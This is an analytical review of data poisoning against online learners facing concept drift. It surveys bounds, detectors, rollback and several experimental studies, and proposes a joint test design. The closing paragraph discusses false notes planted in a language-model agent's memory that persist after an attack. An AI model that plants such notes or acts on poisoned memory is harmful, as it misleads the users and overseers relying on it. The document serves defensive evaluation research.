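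For very large jumps, the delay no longer depends on the size of the jump and is of the order of ln(t₀/α)/ln(1/ε), because even an obvious jump might consist entirely of fakes. The chance that n given items are all fake is εⁿ. Reducing this chance to one in a million or less takes three items at 1% poisoning and five at 5%.

Tang and colleagues also give a detector that comes close to these limits. It compares the oldest observations with the newest over many window lengths, using medians for short windows and a more precise robust average for long ones. The guarantee holds when the poisoned share is below 9%, but the detector needs an upper bound on ε in advance. If that bound is too low, the guarantee does not apply.

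### Evidence from outside the stream

The two-world argument also fails if the learner has evidence the attacker cannot forge. In the example above, a single trusted observation is enough to tell 0 from 1. Real data are noisier, and trusted labels are often rare. Detecting the earlier fall in satisfied diners from 80% to 60% takes about 88 honest reports. If only one report in 100 is trusted and the learner uses only trusted reports, the delay is about 8,800 rounds.

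Old trusted data can also keep a learner from adapting to a real change. Hu and Duan found that a method that mixes stored clean examples into each new task coped better with occasional attacks than one that only penalises changes to the model. The stored examples remained valid in their tests, but after a real change such examples would pull the model towards the old state, as an attacker imitating that state would. For example, if the true value jumped from 0 to 1 but half of each batch still had the old value, a running average would settle at 0.5.

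Recovery can be much faster if the learner knows the source of each item. Suppose ten sources report in rotation, one per round, and the attacker controls at most three of them. The learner accepts a change once four different sources have reported it, since at least one of them must be honest. A forged change is never reported by more than three sources, however many rounds the attack lasts. A real change is reported by four sources within seven rounds, even if the attacker's three come first and repeat the old value. This assumes that reports are noise-free and that the attacker cannot create new sources, though he usually can on a site with free registration.

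Delayed verification limits the damage without preventing it. If the learner finds out after D rounds whether each report was true, it can follow an apparent change immediately and return to a saved model if the change turns out to be forged. A real change and a forged one then look alike for at most D rounds, so when D is smaller than C, the lower bound on the loss falls from CΔ/2 to DΔ/2. With Δ = 1, a burst of 1,000 forgeries and a delay of 20 rounds, the bound falls from 500 to 10. The learner must also undo every update it made from the forged reports, and experiments with rollback show how well this works in practice.

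Hu and Duan propose a form of rollback that needs no verified labels. The learner uses its two latest updates to calculate a score unaffected by all earlier tasks. If the score is unusually high, the learner discards both tasks and returns to the model it had before them. For a linear model with a fixed number K of poisoned tasks, they prove that the squared error after T tasks is at most of the order of K²/T.

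The proof assumes that the true model never changes. For a learner that keeps one number, the score reduces to the difference between the two latest observations. An isolated forgery stands out, but so does the first observation after a real change. The second of two identical forgeries in a row scores zero, as does the second of two noise-free observations from the new state. The score therefore does not distinguish a consistent forgery from real drift.

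### Isolated items and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk, who proposed the relative loss of robustness, draw a distinction that fits these examples. In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker inserts separate corrupted items, for instance by flipping labels. In a *concept-based* attack, the poisoned items form a coherent pattern that looks like a new state of the world. ("Concept" here means the relation between inputs and answers that the learner is trying to follow.)

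Isolated items and false concepts can each interfere with adaptation in two ways. Isolated items copied from the old state slow the learner down, as they did with the median. Isolated items can also make the learner fit noise, so that it generalises badly after the real change. A false concept can make the learner adapt when nothing has changed, as the burst of ones did, or reinforce the old state so strongly that the learner fails to detect a real change.

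Outlier filters can catch some isolated poisoned items, particularly at low poisoning rates. They are much less useful against a false concept, because its items are consistent with one another, but the attacker needs to know more about the honest data to construct a false concept. Li and Yu tested change detection on almost four years of daily air-pollution readings from Beijing. A standard robust method found two changes in the original data. After Li and Yu altered some readings to create a false change in January 2020, that method found only the false change. Their own method found the same two changes in both versions.

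According to Korycki and Krawczyk, isolated poisoned items do not trigger false drift alarms, but this depends on how many there are and how sensitive the detector is. If an attacker starts replacing a random 5% of restaurant reports with complaints, the share of satisfied reports falls from 80% to 76%. A detector tuned to a fall of this size, with one false alarm per 10,000 reports, would raise an alarm after about 1,900 reports, even though every fake was placed at random. Poisoning with isolated items therefore differs in degree from poisoning with a false concept, because many isolated items can add up to one.

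Korycki and Krawczyk suggest using persistence to tell real drift from poisoning, since real drift tends to become more prominent over time, while attacks are often periodic and make up a small part of the stream. The learner can wait to see whether a change lasts, but waiting slows its response to real drift, as a longer window does. Each of their false concepts had 250 items. To withstand 250 such items in a row, the median in the earlier example would need a window of 500, and it would then follow real changes only after 251 steps.

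### Recovery after an attack ends

If the world has not changed when an attack stops, the learner only has to return to its previous state. Time to recover is then measured from the end of the attack, not from the onset of drift, and a slow learner can recover sooner because it moved less during the attack.

Suppose two running averages have settled at the true value of 1, and for 20 steps an attacker replaces 20% of the observations with −1. The average observation falls to 0.6. With η = 0.05, the expected error reaches 0.26 by the end of the attack and takes another 19 steps to fall back within the tolerance of 0.1. With η = 0.01, the expected error reaches only 0.07, so it never exceeds the tolerance.

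The ranking reverses when the attack lasts longer.

| Length of attack | Error at the end, η = 0.05 | Steps back to 0.1 | Error at the end, η = 0.01 | Steps back to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 19 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 26 | 0.16 | 46 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 28 | 0.35 | 124 |

The fast learner's error levels off at 0.4, so extending an attack past about 50 steps hardly adds to its recovery time. The slow learner keeps moving away from the truth and then takes much longer to return. It also takes about five times as long to follow a real jump on clean feedback.

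Recovery time, counted from the end of the attack, leaves out the harm done before then. In the 20-step attack, the fast learner's expected error rises above the tolerance at the sixth step and stays above it for 33 steps, 15 during the attack and 18 after it. An experiment should report both the total time above the tolerance and the time from the last poisoned item to recovery.

Both averages recover because they keep receiving honest observations of the value they estimate. The restaurant site that permanently dropped the better restaurant receives no more observations of it, so the site's recovery time is infinite even though the attack ended after 442 rounds.

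## What have experiments with poisoned and drifting data found?

Most experiments have studied poisoning and drift separately. Only one of the studies below measured how long a learner took to recover in runs with both. The others show that the damage from a given share of poisoned data depends heavily on timing, and that a defence can do harm when there is no attack.

### Two early tests

*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tested two defences on a classifier that learned to recognise handwritten digits from batches of 32 images. The attacker computed the poisoned images in advance and mixed them at random with honest ones during one part of the stream.

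One defence skips any item whose label the model gives a probability below 10%. With 10% of the data poisoned, an attack aimed at sixes and nines raised the error between those two digits from 12% to 25%. The defence removed this effect and did no harm on clean feedback, but the honest data did not change during the experiment. If sixes and nines really swapped labels, a confident model would give the new, correct labels a probability below 10%, and the defence would reject the items the model needed to learn the change. Collinge and colleagues warn that a high threshold makes it harder to follow natural drift.

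The other defence runs a fast and a slow copy of the classifier, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and combines their outputs:

λ · (output of the fast copy) + (1 − λ) · (output of the slow copy)

The learner adjusts λ between 0.08 and 0.92 to reduce the loss on 200 clean validation images. In a test with 17% of the data poisoned, λ started at 0.92, fell to 0.08 during the attack and returned to 0.92 once the fast copy had recovered. The paper concludes that the combination also speeds up recovery, but it gives no recovery rule or number of steps.

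Like any defence that relies on stored clean data, this one could do harm after a real change in the data, because old validation images would move λ towards the slow copy. The slow copy would be of little help, because a running average with a step size of 0.0001 needs about 23,000 updates to close 90% of a gap, compared with 22 at 0.1.

The tests in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) were much larger. Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 streams of one to ten million items, six generated with known kinds of drift. The learner was a decision tree that adapts when a drift detector raises an alarm. They compared five standard detectors with their own, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical items and detects drift from trends in its reconstruction error.

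One experiment flipped the labels of a random 5% to 25% of items. Another injected 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. Even 100 false concepts make up only 25,000 items, or about 2.5% of the shortest streams, yet they did more damage than the random flips. The published scores are labelled "relative loss of robustness" but appear to show the share of performance retained. Averaged over the 12 streams, the best standard detector scored 0.66 under random flips and 0.46 under false concepts, while the new detector scored 0.82 and 0.75.

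The new detector has two safeguards. A robust gradient limits the effect of extreme items on each update, and a noise model can switch off inputs that look corrupted. Korycki and Krawczyk tested them separately and got these average scores.

| Version of the new detector | Random flips | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
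| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The robust gradient added 0.13 under both attacks. The noise model added little under random flips but 0.25 under false concepts, so it provided most of the protection against this coherent poison.

Some of the scores are hard to believe. On a protein dataset with 9.6 million items and two classes, the false concepts made up at most 0.26% of the stream, and the best standard detectors scored 0.26. If that is the share of accuracy retained, the tree was wrong on about three quarters of the items or more. With 100 false concepts spread evenly, it would have had about 96,000 clean items after each one to recover. The trees may have failed to recover, or the score may measure something else. A recovery curve would show which, but the paper reports no recovery times, even for the generated streams, where the experimenters could set the time of each drift.

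The paper also doesn't make clear whether predictions on flipped items were scored against the true labels or the false ones. If scored against the false labels, a perfect classifier would lose 15% of its accuracy on average over the five flip rates. The new detector's best score under flips was 0.95, which suggests that the true labels were used, again assuming the scores show the share of accuracy retained.

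### Spikes and level shifts in forecasts

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) studied forecasting models that stay fixed while a small online learner corrects their output. The learner is a Kalman filter, which weighs each new observation according to how uncertain its current estimate is. They poisoned only the values the filter learned from and scored its forecasts against the true values, which measured clean loss directly. They used five records and three forecasting models, with three runs for each combination.

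The experiments tested a gate with two parts. One limits or skips updates from surprising observations, and the other monitors for drift and makes the filter adapt faster after an alarm. With 5% of the data poisoned by isolated spikes at random steps, forecasting error rose as follows relative to the same runs without poison.

| Record | No gate | Limit and skip only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
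| Transformer, ETTh2 | +332% | +15% | +24% |
| Transformer, ETTm1 | +268% | +63% | +628% |
| Road traffic | +373% | +11% | +35% |
| Electricity use | +4% | +1% | −31% |

Limiting and skipping updates helped a great deal on the three records where spikes did real damage. Adding the drift response made results worse on all three. The table leaves out the fifth record, weather, because six of the nine runs with the full gate diverged on it.

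The same 5% did far more harm as one continuous block, even though the corruption budget was half as large. Han and Qu shifted the values in the block by three units, compared with six for a spike. On the two transformer records, error rose by 780% to 1,930% for every learner they tested, and the gated learners often did worst.

Limiting each update doesn't stop a level shift. Suppose a running average with η = 0.05 treats any difference larger than 1 as 1. A single spike of 6 then moves the score by 0.05 instead of 0.3. A lasting shift of 3 also moves it by only 0.05 per step at first, but every step is in the same direction, so the score comes within 0.1 of the false level after 85 steps, compared with 67 without the limit. A 5% block lasts about 650 steps in even the shortest of the five records. The score would also take 85 steps to follow a real change of the same size, so the limit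 slows recovery without giving much protection against a long burst.

In a separate test on synthetic data with sudden changes, Han and Qu did measure recovery. These are averages over three runs.

| Learner | Mean recovery time (steps) | Final cumulative error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without a gate | 117 | 0.097 |
| Filter with the full gate | 140 | 0.385 |
| Plain gradient descent | 231 | 0.330 |

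The full gate was meant to speed up adaptation, but it slowed the filter by 20% and quadrupled its error. The filter was slower with the gate in all three runs, which would happen by chance one time in eight if it were equally fast with and without the gate. The gated filter recovered much sooner than gradient descent but still built up more error, so recovery time alone is an incomplete measure of performance here.

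When the learner never recovered from a change, the paper records the recovery time as the longest time searched, and it does not say how often this happened. The paper reports no poisoning in this test, and its table of recovery times omits the version that only limits and skips updates. That version did best against spikes among the three filters in the first table, so how much the most useful part of the gate slows recovery is still unknown.

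In theory, the drift monitor has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, provided that the order of the scores it tracks carries no information. It raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs on the unpoisoned records. Some of those alarms could reflect real drift, since nobody knows whether the records are stationary. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data without drift, compared with at most 1 of 60 runs when the scores were independent random numbers. The false alarms probably occur because the monitor tracks the errors of a learner that keeps changing, and those errors depend on one another.

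False alarms harmed the gated filter on the unpoisoned weather record. With two of the three forecasting models, it diverged at the same step in every run. Han and Qu traced this to the part of the drift response that partly resets the filter's uncertainty. The divergence disappeared when the true values arrived 96 steps late, although the gated filter still did worse than the ungated one. An experimenter who added poison without first running the learner on clean data would have attributed the divergence to the attack.

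### A transmitter that the receivers learn to ignore

In *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, Ardic and Koyuncu (2026) simulated radio receivers that learn the normal background power and raise an alarm when an unauthorised transmitter appears. Each receiver keeps a running average and mixes in its neighbours' estimates. If the transmitter stays on, the receivers gradually learn to treat its signal as background. The simulation supplies the true background, so the receivers' error can be measured exactly.

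In the recovery experiment, the transmitter stayed on for 800 samples while the background drifted. A learner without a gate stopped raising the alarm after about 150 samples. A gate that froze the model kept the alarm on, but the frozen estimate fell behind the background by 0.79 dB. After the transmitter switched off, the learner needed 306 ± 12 samples to recover, over 20 runs. A drift-aware version, which keeps moving its estimate at the last known rate of drift while the gate is closed, needed 50 ± 8 samples.

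The paper gives no rule for deciding when a learner has recovered. With the step size of 0.015 used in its main experiments, a running average closes 90% of a gap in 153 samples and 99% in 305. The 306-sample recovery could therefore reflect a very strict tolerance, or a looser one plus a delay before learning resumes. The sixfold difference between the two versions is informative if the same rule applied to both, but the sample counts are hard to compare with those of other studies.

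The drift-aware learner is more vulnerable to a slow attack. When the transmitter raised its power to 1.8 dB over 1,200 samples, the change stayed below the gates' thresholds in every run, and all the learners' estimates followed it. The frozen-gate estimate ended 1.73 dB too high and the drift-aware estimate 1.84 dB too high. The drift-aware estimate then overshot to 2.01 dB after the power levelled off, because it continued the false trend. This extra error is small compared with the error both learners share.

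Ardic and Koyuncu also varied the timing of the poison but not its amount. The transmitter affected 100 of 400 samples, either in one burst or in shorter ones. One gate averaged its score over about ten samples, and another judged each sample separately.

| Gate | Poisoned samples accepted, one burst of 100 | Resulting error | Poisoned samples accepted, single samples | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
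| Averaged score | 8.6% | −0.07 dB | 99.6% | +0.27 dB |
| Each sample separately | 71.8% | +0.14 dB | about 62% | about +0.05 dB |

Without a gate, the error was between 0.30 and 0.37 dB for every burst length. The averaging gate was almost useless against single samples. Using both gates kept the error at or below 0.04 dB for every burst length, although the learner fell slightly behind the background during long bursts.

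Isolated poison was easier to handle than sustained poison in the forecasting study, but harder for the averaging gate here. The size of each alteration probably explains much of the difference. A forecasting spike was six times the normal scale of the data, so it stood out on its own. The transmitter added at most 1.8 dB to measurements with a standard deviation of 1 dB, so a single affected sample often looked normal and only a run of them revealed the poisoning. A test therefore has to vary both the size and the grouping of the poison.

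The study also contains a measured degradation curve with drift in the background. For a receiver out of the transmitter's range and without any defence, the error that reached it through its neighbours was

0.451p − 0.055 dB

where p is the share of time the transmitter was on. The relation was almost perfectly straight, as the paper's theorem predicts for a linear learner. The constant is the lag caused by drift alone, and a run without the transmitter gave nearly the same value, −0.060 ± 0.012. For this learner, the effects of poison and drift on average error simply add up. The gates react to what they receive, so this result does not carry over to gated learners.

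### Checks before a new model goes live

Testing an update before relying on it can also protect a learner. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy that responds to suspected drift by retraining, alerting a person or returning to the previous model. A retrained model first serves 20% of the traffic and then all of it, with the old model on standby. The policy keeps the retrained model only if it does well enough in both stages.

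This trial more than doubles the time the policy takes to adapt fully to drift. With the default settings, labels arrive 800 items late and the policy waits for 1,890 labelled items from after the change, so it retrains 2,690 items after drift begins. The two trial stages, each with its own wait for labels, take another 3,700. Final approval therefore comes at least 6,390 items after the onset of drift, although some users get the new model earlier. If the data drift again before then, the policy never finishes adapting.

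Sadeghian and colleagues compared the policy with six alternatives on 13 streams. They scored each by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. This is unsurprising, because replacing a bad retrain then lowers the score very little. At higher penalties, the full policy scored better on four streams than retraining after every alarm, retraining on a schedule or doing nothing, though only within a limited range of penalties on each stream.

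The policy also retrained before the true onset of drift only an eighth to a third as often as the learner that retrained after every alarm. But its overall score was still lower on most of the streams with known onsets.

One of the streams contained inputs corrupted by a simulated fault in the data feed, not by an attack, and the labels stayed correct. A filter looks for missing values, frozen features and unusual means or variances. It also checks how much a feature changes from one item to the next, because randomly resampling a feature's values can leave its mean and variance almost unchanged. The filter is meant to catch obvious corruption and leave subtler cases to the trial. On the stream designed to show the value of rollback, the policy rolled back, but the retraining policies scored higher.

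The study comes close to testing how an earlier disturbance affects later recovery. After a rollback caused by corruption, the policy blocks retraining until 200 clean items have arrived in a row or a time limit expires. Real drift could begin during that wait. On the stream planned for this question, this rule made no difference. On another stream, it allowed the learner to start adapting again where a single fixed waiting period did not. The second result is weaker evidence because the experimenters designed that stream after seeing the first result.

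The overall score combines recovery with other aspects of performance, so a learner that recovers slowly but rarely retrains can score the same as one that recovers quickly but retrains more often. Reporting recovery times separately would be useful.

### Poisoned network traffic and drift alarms

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned records of network traffic from smart devices and trained five tree-based online learners on them. Their defence uses the same kind of attack to create an extra training item and gives the learner both versions. They varied the poisoned share from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points and published detailed results for 0, 40 and 100%. The accuracies below are for three of the learners when labels were flipped.

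| Learner | Defence | 0% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | No | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding tree | Yes | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging bagging | No | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging bagging | Yes | 42.9% | 29.6% | 54.3% |
| Streaming random patches | No | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Streaming random patches | Yes | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |

The undefended Hoeffding tree had probably learned nothing that poison could damage. It showed no degradation at up to 40% poisoning, but its accuracy, precision and F1 score all match those of a rule that always picks the same class, if that class makes up 94.2% of the data. A degradation curve should therefore include such a rule for comparison.

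Nwokoye and colleagues call the defended random patches learner the most robust against flipped labels because it had the highest F1 score at 100% poisoning. But its accuracy at that level was 90.6%, lower than the constant rule's, and on clean data the defence cut its accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2%. The defence may itself be flipping labels. With two classes, this would correct the labels that the attacker had already flipped, so the defence would help most when every label is false and mislead the learner when every label is true.

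The study also counted a drift detector's alarms. With flipped labels, the undefended Hoeffding tree set off 13 alarms at 0% poison, 13 at 40% and 10 at 100%. Leveraging bagging set off 0, 15 and 10 at the same levels. The number of alarms was therefore a poor measure of the amount of poison.

Nwokoye and colleagues then checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned items and found no overlap for flipped labels. That can't be right if the detector was running on the poisoned stream, because at a 100% poisoning rate every alarm must coincide with a poisoned item. The alarms may have come from separate test data, in which case the overlap doesn't measure the detector's ability to recognise poison.

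The experiment did not introduce drift at a known time, so it cannot be used to measure recovery time. It also had no repeated runs, and its lowest nonzero rate, 20%, is too high to reveal a failure at 1%.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

| Study | Poison and drift in the same run | Clean reference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collinge and colleagues | No | Test error | Curves only |
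| Korycki and Krawczyk | Yes | Unclear | Not timed |
| Han and Qu | No known drift in the poisoned runs | True values | Timed, without reported poison |
| Ardic and Koyuncu | Yes | True background | Timed, no stated rule |
| Sadeghian and colleagues | In some streams, as input faults | True labels | Not timed, included in an overall score |
| Nwokoye and colleagues | No known drift | Test accuracy | Not timed |

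None of the six studies reports how many runs failed to recover. None measures recovery time while varying both the share of poisoned data and its timing relative to a known change in the data, so they cannot show what share prevents recovery in a learner that normally recovers.

### A joint test of poisoning and drift

A test can fill this gap with runs of 10,000 steps, in which any drift begins after step 4,000. A third of the runs have no drift, a third change suddenly, and in the rest the new state gradually replaces the old one over 1,000 steps. The attack lasts 1,000 steps and ends just before the change, starts with it, or starts at step 7,000, when most learners should have recovered. Runs without drift use the same attack times.

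The number of poisoned items is 0, 10, 30, 100 or 300, which is 0 to 3% of the run but up to 30% of the window. Reports should give both percentages, since they describe very different threats. Each nonzero number needs testing with at least three attacks: false items scattered at random, the same number in one burst, and an adaptive attack that uses knowledge of the current model and the defence. The adaptive attack needs retuning for each window and each poisoned share, because an attack tuned for a stable stream may be weak during drift.

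Clean loss is measured by testing frozen copies of the learner on unpoisoned items that neither the learner nor its defence may use. If a defence uses trusted data, like the 200 images in the 2019 test, those data count as part of the defence, and the report should say how many items there are and how old they are.

The experimenter fixes the tolerance, the holding period and the reference model before the first run. The experimenter then measures recovery time from the onset of drift, as usual. If later poison pushes the learner out of tolerance again, the experimenter also measures a second recovery time from the end of the attack. Runs without drift need only this second measurement.

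A worked example shows what the results might look like. The true value is 0, and in the runs with drift it jumps to 1. Honest observations have no scatter, and the attacker replaces a random 300 of the 1,000 observations in the window with −1. One learner keeps a running average with η = 0.05. The other does the same but rejects any observation more than 0.5 from its current score. The loss is the absolute value of the expected error, and the tolerance is 0.1.

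| Learner | Drift | Attack | Average clean loss | Worst loss | Recovery time (steps) | Censored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | None | From step 4,001 | 0.030 | 0.3 | 22 after the attack | 0% |
| Rejects surprises | None | From step 4,001 | 0 | 0 | None needed | 0% |
| Running average | Sudden | None | 0.002 | 1.0 | 45 | 0% |
| Rejects surprises | Sudden | None | 0.600 | 1.0 | More than 6,000 | 100% |
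| Running average | Sudden | Before the change | 0.032 | 1.3 | 51 | 0% |
| Running average | Sudden | From the change | 0.062 | 1.0 | 1,035 | 0% |
| Running average | Sudden | From step 7,001 | 0.062 | 1.0 | 45, then 35 after the attack | 0% |

The learner that rejects surprises performs perfectly when tested with poison alone, but it never recovers from a real change, even on clean feedback. Only the runs with drift reveal this failure. For the running average, the same 300 items hardly delay recovery if they come before the change but multiply the recovery time by 23 if they come right after it. The last two rows have the same average loss and the same worst loss, so only the recovery times distinguish them. If the runs had stopped 1,000 steps after the change, every recovery time in the second-to-last row would have been censored.

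The full design has 111 combinations of drift, poison share, window and attack, including three without poison. At 30 runs each, that is 3,330 runs per learner, which takes little compute for a running average but a lot for a large model. A smaller first experiment could use four combinations, pairing no drift and sudden drift with either no poison or the highest poison share from the onset of the change. The experimenter can then use the remaining runs in the parts of the design where recovery time or the share of censored runs changes most.

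When a language-model agent writes lessons into a memory, a false note may stay there until something deletes or overrides it, whereas old poison in a running average fades. For these agents, the frozen copy must therefore include the memory, and the run should continue for some time after the last poisoned item. The tester should also record whether the false note is still there when the agent's performance returns to normal, because the agent could use it again in a later task.
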